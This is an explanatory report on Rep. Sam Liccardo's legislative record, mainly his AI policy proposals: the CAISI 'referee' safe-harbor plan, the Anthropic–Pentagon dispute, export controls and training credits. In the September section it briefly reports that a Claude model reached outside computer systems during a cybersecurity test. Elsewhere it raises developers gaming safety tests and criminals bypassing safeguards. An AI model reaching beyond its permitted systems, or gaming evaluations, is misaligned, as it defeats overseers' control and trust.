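Liccardo's bills against what he considers abuses by the Trump administration have had much less success. The MEME Act would make it a crime for federal officials to profit from their positions by issuing cryptocurrency, securities or similar assets. One target was Trump, who had launched a "meme coin," a cryptocurrency that trades mainly on publicity. Anyone seeking a favor from an official who sells such a coin can easily pay him by buying it. The bill had 33 cosponsors by the end of 2025, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo’s First Term Defined by Bipartisanship* (2025).

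Liccardo told Rusch that he wanted crypto rules that would give investors transparency without killing the industry. He was an original cosponsor of a House bill to regulate stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The Senate's version became law in 2025.

After Trump sent the National Guard into Los Angeles in 2025, Liccardo introduced the SUN Act to restrict military deployments in American cities. It drew 56 cosponsors, and a related bill on the military's role in law enforcement drew 31. Another of his bills would let local governments sue when the federal government fails to provide funds they are due.

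His office said that he wrote these bills "anticipating a future change in leadership," so he did not expect the Republican House to pass them. The bills put his position on record and give Democrats text to work from later. He told San José Spotlight that his list of bills wouldn't be "terribly impressive" until Republicans joined them.

He worked with Republicans on some other subjects. In July 2026 he, another Democrat and two Republicans introduced a bill to protect from deportation Afghans, many of whom had worked with American forces. In August he and five committee colleagues proposed to ban social media companies from selling faster access to market-moving posts by government employees. He voted against funding for the Department of Homeland Security in January 2026 and against a $1.15 trillion defense bill in July.

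Sam Liccardo's office (2026) reported that he secured $10,995,144 in a federal spending bill for local projects, including affordable housing and coastal protection. He has also encouraged local governments to use zoning against new immigration detention centers. San Mateo County's supervisors voted unanimously in August to draft an emergency moratorium after he testified in favor of restrictions. Local rules may constrain private landowners and contractors, but it is doubtful that they can bind the federal government, because federal law generally overrides local law.

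### Re-election and the next Congress

Liccardo had an easier path to re-election. He took 75.6% in the June 2026 primary, and a Republican, Peter Sundin Soulé, came second with 10.8%, according to *California Election Results 2026* (2026). His 77% in November was close to Biden's 2020 share in the district as drawn for the 2024 race, so it reflects the area's support for Democrats more than Liccardo's own appeal. His win over Low, another Democrat, was a harder test of that appeal.

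Democrats also won the House majority, so from January 2027 their committee chairs will decide which bills get hearings and will be able to issue subpoenas. In October, Liccardo and other Silicon Valley lawmakers announced plans to investigate Elon Musk's role in national security technology, according to Capitol Releases' *Sam T. Liccardo* (2026). His main legislative priorities remain housing and the cost of living. The MEME and SUN Acts now have a better chance of passing the House, but Trump can veto both.

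Each new Congress makes its own committee assignments. In 2025 the Financial Services Committee settled its Democratic subcommittee seats on January 22, so on a similar schedule Liccardo would get his next ones in late January 2027. He is unlikely to lead the subcommittee that covers AI because of seniority: he was listed last among its nine Democrats in 2025.

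## What does he say should be done about AI, and what has he done?

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of Liccardo's proposals on AI. His record on the subject consists of op-eds, bills, letters and an amendment that failed in committee.

### Against a data center moratorium

Liccardo began the year by disagreeing with the left of his own party. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont, an independent who sits with the Democrats, had called for a moratorium on building data centers, which house the computers that AI runs on. His bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would also stop upgrades to existing data centers. According to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), the ban would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, ensuring that workers benefit from AI's economic gains, and protecting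 communities from higher energy costs and environmental harm.

Liccardo replied in *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026), a February 9 op-ed. He argued that no amount of regulation would stop AI development, and that slowing it would let China write the rules for the next century. The Sanders bill partly addresses the concern about China by banning exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable policies. But China makes its own chips, so an American pause would probably still help it catch up.

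He took the worries behind the moratorium seriously, especially lost jobs and rising electricity bills, and wanted to use the construction boom to address them. He argued that AI companies want speed above all, so Congress should create a single permitting process for data centers, with faster approvals for companies that build their own small power grids or pay for the grid improvements and batteries their data centers need. This is a reasonable trade if delays cost the companies more than the equipment does. But a single process could reduce local governments' say over what gets built near their residents. Liccardo promised terms that would protect residents and their electricity rates, but he didn't specify any.

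### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Less than a month later, Liccardo defended Anthropic, which had sought guardrails to keep the military from using its Claude AI models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to force the company to remove its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private industry for national defense. The Pentagon also threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain threat, which Liccardo said would prevent other agencies from buying its software.

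The Financial Services Committee was due to vote that week on renewing the Defense Production Act, and Liccardo used the occasion to propose an amendment. It would stop federal agencies from retaliating against developers that limit the use of their high-risk technologies to reduce risks to Americans, according to his office's *Silicon Valley Legislator Previews Congressional Action in Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute* (2026). The committee rejected it on March 4 on a party-line vote, according to his office's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026).

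In his speech to the committee, Liccardo accepted that the Pentagon may ignore a supplier's advice or buy from a competitor, but he objected that it was punishing Anthropic for asking. The Pentagon had said it would follow the law when it used AI. Liccardo answered that "there is no law," because Congress had not passed one. He also recalled that the Supreme Court had stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

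One could object that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the military uses its tools, but the amendment would have left the Pentagon most of that power, since it could still have bought a different model. Distinguishing retaliation from an ordinary security judgment would have been harder. An official might label a supplier a supply chain threat out of a sincere belief that a company able to refuse certain uses is a risk in wartime. Liccardo would see the same label as punishment, and a court might have had to determine the official's motive.

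### The "referee" proposal

Liccardo's main idea for AI safety appeared on May 22 in the *Washington Post*. The Trump administration had just delayed an executive order on government scrutiny of AI models. Earlier it had proposed penalizing states that regulated AI safety, without offering a federal substitute. It then suggested a federal system for blocking unsafe models, but backed away from that too. Liccardo (2026), in *AI doesn’t need a regulator. It needs a referee*, argued that Congress should replace this improvised policy with a law that did not rely on conventional regulation.

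Liccardo's referee would find out which products are safest and use them as the standard for everyone else, whereas a regulator sets safety rules in advance and keeps products that break them off the market. He would give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices for each category of risk, such as cybersecurity or privacy, and determine which frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) meet them.

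The reward would be federal preemption, meaning that federal law would displace state law on the same matter. A model that met CAISI's standard for one type of risk would get a safe harbor, or protection from liability under state law, for that risk. CAISI would raise the standard as developers improved.

Suppose CAISI is judging how well two developers of frontier models, A and B, prevent criminals from using their models to break into computers. A screens every request with a second AI system and blocks 95% of the attacks in CAISI's tests. B relies on its model to refuse and blocks 80%. CAISI adopts A's screening as the best practice, so A gets the safe harbor for cybersecurity. If a criminal then uses A's model to attack a hospital, the hospital can't hold A liable under state law, but it could still sue B if the criminal had used B's model.

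B now has a reason to copy A's screening and improve on it. If B reaches 98%, CAISI can raise the standard, and A has to catch up to keep its protection. Each category is separate, so B might have had a safe harbor for privacy all along. The numbers are invented. Liccardo left some important details open, including whether A would stay protected against claims over attacks that happened before the standard rose.

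### Would it make AI safer?

Liccardo prefers this approach because nobody fully understands how AI models work. Developers can reduce some risks, he wrote, but can't predict or explain everything a model will do. Criminals can get around a model's safeguards, and AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, can create dangers of their own. So he doubts that rules based on today's tests would be effective. He expects companies' desire to beat their competitors and avoid lawsuits to be more effective.

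But CAISI would need tests too, and if testing is too unreliable to support fixed rules, it is also a questionable basis for deciding who gets legal protection. The best defense of his plan is that comparing two models is easier than proving that either is safe. A test that misses many dangers may still show correctly that one model's safeguards work better than another's. This defense fails if one model scores higher for reasons unrelated to safety, or if developers learn to do well on the test without making their models safer. They would have a strong incentive to do that, since a safe harbor could be worth a lot of money.

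The plan also judges models only against each other. If criminals can easily get around every model's safeguards, the least bad model would still set the standard and earn protection. Liccardo proposed no minimum level of safety. He could fix this by adding one and letting CAISI withhold the safe harbor from everyone in a category until someone reached it.

Competition might not keep raising the standard, either. A leading developer gains from improving if its rivals then lose their protection. But improvements cost money, and once every developer meets the standard, they can all keep their safe harbors without improving further. With only a few companies at the frontier, they could plausibly all stop improving. State liability, by contrast, gives a company some reason to keep preventing harm even when its competitors do no better, and it lets injured people seek compensation.

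Liccardo acknowledged another weakness, that politicians might try to influence CAISI's decisions, "particularly under this administration." He called for whistleblower protections and barriers against political interference. Those barriers would have to be strong, because CAISI is part of a department whose secretary the president can fire. His plan would leave other federal agencies' powers unchanged, so a bank or drug maker that uses AI, for example, would still have to follow its usual regulator's rules. He admitted that neither his plan nor any other law would eliminate AI's risks.

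### The bill and the fight over preemption

Liccardo wrote in May that he was introducing a bill to put the plan into law, but he gave no bill number, and it is unclear whether he introduced it. Capitol Releases lists 25 releases from his office between June 18 and October 27, and none of their titles mentions the bill, though he may have introduced it in the four weeks before that. It has not become law, and the op-ed remains the best guide to what he wants.

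The case for preemption is that developers sell the same models nationwide, so fifty sets of rules could be expensive to follow, and a large state could in effect set policy for the others. Liccardo described a "minefield of potentially conflicting AI safety laws." So far, though, state laws conflict less than that suggests. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier AI that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* likewise found that several states' bills share the same core priorities. Similar laws can still differ in costly details, and companies also face ordinary lawsuits over harm. But if state laws are largely compatible, companies gain less from escaping them, which makes Liccardo's safe harbor less valuable to them.

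The case against preemption is that states often act when Congress doesn't. Liccardo made part of this case in March, when he complained that Congress had failed for 30 years to pass a simple data privacy law and that Republicans wanted to block state AI laws without replacing them. His plan fits that complaint because companies would have to earn their protection, but it would still let a federal agency cancel protections that a state had chosen for its residents.

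The Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, would instead displace state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026), and impose rules on developers, such as independent audits. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of the draft. Some of their criticism would not apply to a plan that protects only the safest models.

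The draft would also establish CAISI in law for the first time and authorize $100 million a year for three years, but CAISI's standards would remain voluntary. Much would have to change before CAISI could fill the role in Liccardo's plan, where its judgments would decide who could be held liable under state law.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

On June 12, three weeks after the op-ed, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Six days later, Liccardo, Obernolte, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Scott Franklin wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Liccardo's office, they asked what legal authority and technical evaluations the department had relied on, how Anthropic could regain permission to distribute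 the models, and whether other developers might face the same treatment. They were also concerned that the controls could restrict the models' use within the United States. They asked for an answer by June 26.

The administration lifted the controls around the end of June, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The timing doesn't show that the letter caused this, since the dispute had already had wide political effects in Washington and abroad. Lifting the controls also didn't settle the most lasting question in the letter, which was what standard the department would apply next time.

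### Tax credits for training

On June 24 Liccardo and fellow California Democrat Jimmy Panetta introduced the SKILL Act, a bill based on the training proposal in Liccardo's February op-ed. It would give employers tax credits for designing courses with public colleges or registered apprenticeship programs in fast-growing fields. An employer would receive $2,500 for each student who completed a program and another $2,500 for each graduate it hired. According to his office's *Rep. Liccardo Introduces SKILL Act to Prepare Workers* (2026), the government would divide $500 million a year in credits among the states by population.

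That would pay for 200,000 students a year if employers hired none of them, or 100,000 if they hired them all. Those numbers are useful for a training program but small next to the worst forecasts his office cited when it announced the bill, which warned that AI could push unemployment as high as 20%. That would leave tens of millions of Americans out of work. Training also can't help much if the new jobs don't exist.

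Liccardo argues that employers will know which skills they need before the government does. As mayor, he helped connect an airline short of mechanics with a California State University campus, which extended its engine mechanic program to aviation. When he presented the bill at West Valley College, he noted that Nvidia was hiring 3,000 software engineers, Local News Matters reported. The college's dean of science and math said students there could earn a certificate in 15 or 16 weeks and start at $91,000. But Liccardo had worked with the district's chancellor for years, and he acknowledged that not every college has such relationships.

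The objection Liccardo once made to subsidies for Amazon could also be made to this bill. A company could collect $5,000 for each electrician it trains and hires, even if it would have done so without the credit. The case for a subsidy is stronger here, though, because companies tend to train too few workers when competitors may hire them away. The bill's endorsers include the American Association of Community Colleges, as well as the technology association TechNet and the software company Workday, whose industry would benefit from the credits.

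Liccardo and Panetta have introduced the SKILL Act, but Liccardo's office had not announced a vote on it as of late October. Because it is a tax bill, the Ways and Means Committee would also need to approve it.

### The September appeals

In early September a researcher resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. The next day, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in which a Claude model had reached outside computer systems during a cybersecurity test. On September 11 Liccardo's office announced an appeal to House Speaker Mike Johnson to reconvene the House and advance bipartisan AI safeguards. Five days later it announced that more than 100 House Democrats were demanding that Congress stay in session to deal with what they called an AI crisis.

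The appeals were about scheduling because House members had already written and debated many bills. On September 17, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The speaker largely controls which bills get a vote, so the Democrats could do little except apply pressure.

They did not get a law that month. Senate Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills. Instead, President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits on September 29, Lau and colleagues reported.

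### Working with China on AI safety

Liccardo and Kevin Kiley, a California independent, announced a bill on September 22 to establish U.S.-China coordination on frontier AI safety. In the headline of their announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, they promised to move the two countries beyond the "red phone," a reference to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The bill seems intended to get the two governments working together before something goes wrong, rather than just talking afterward.

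The bill complements his February argument. If the main reason not to slow down is that China would gain an advantage, an agreement with China would make caution less of a disadvantage. But Congress can only direct American officials to seek cooperation. It can't make China take part or keep its promises, and each government would worry about revealing too much to a rival.

This bill and the SKILL Act will expire unless Congress passes them before its two-year term ends in early January 2027, and Liccardo would then have to reintroduce them.

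### Elon Musk and the military

Liccardo's plan to investigate Elon Musk's role in national security technology concerns satellites rather than AI. Musk's company SpaceX provides Starshield, a satellite service that Ukrainian forces rely on in their war with Russia. After reports that restrictions on the service had disrupted Ukraine's drones and air defenses, Liccardo and other Silicon Valley lawmakers wrote to White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles on October 23. They demanded a government-wide investigation into who had ordered the restrictions and promised that the next Congress would examine federal funding for Musk's companies, including more than $700 million for rural broadband (Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, 2026).

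Mollman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's influence over military operations faces renewed Republican scrutiny* that by December 6 lawmakers still had not established whether SpaceX had acted alone or on the administration's instructions. But an inquiry had become more likely. Two House Republicans had raised their own concerns, and one of them had called for Musk and Hegseth to be questioned together. Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House Intelligence Committee, had warned that Congress could restrict funding for SpaceX systems unless it got answers.

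The Starshield dispute differs in important ways from Anthropic's, in which Liccardo wanted in March to protect a contractor that limited the military's use of its technology. Anthropic stated its limits openly, and the Pentagon could have chosen another supplier. The Starshield restrictions came without a clear explanation and affected forces already relying on the service in battle. Liccardo's amendment also covered only limits meant to protect Americans. Still, both disputes involve how much control a private company should have over military technology, so his letter and his defense of Anthropic can appear to conflict. A law protecting companies' restrictions would need to separate the two cases clearly.

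### The Frontier Act, and whether his view changed

After Liccardo's re-election, Pulcrano asked him about a multibillion-dollar cryptocurrency theft attributed to hackers working for a foreign state. Liccardo cited the Frontier Act, which he called the largest of several House bills, and said he had been discussing it with its sponsors, Trahan and Obernolte. He expected AI-assisted hacking alone to have "hugely disruptive impacts" on the financial system and hoped Congress and the president would act "before it becomes catastrophic."

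The Frontier Act turns one part of the Great American AI Act into a separate bill. It would require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Audits could reveal weak safeguards before criminals exploit them, but they wouldn't directly protect a bank from attack. The House had not passed the bill when Liccardo spoke, so its sponsors also face the January deadline.

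His sense of urgency grew during the year. In February he wrote about jobs and electricity and emphasized the danger of falling behind China. By autumn he was more concerned that Congress would act too late. Some of the difference comes from the subject, since the February op-ed replied to a proposal about data centers. But in March he was already relaying AI researchers' warnings about misuse, and he cited a Gallup survey in which large majorities of both parties wanted safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

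He also became more supportive of conventional regulation, or at least more willing to settle for it. In May he had called federal requirements for published safety protocols and independent evaluations "good first steps," but said they should not reassure anyone much. By November, a bill built on similar requirements was his main example of how Congress could respond. He may have come to value audits more, or decided that a bipartisan bill had a better chance than his own plan. The two approaches are compatible, because CAISI would need much of the information from audits to decide which models are safest.
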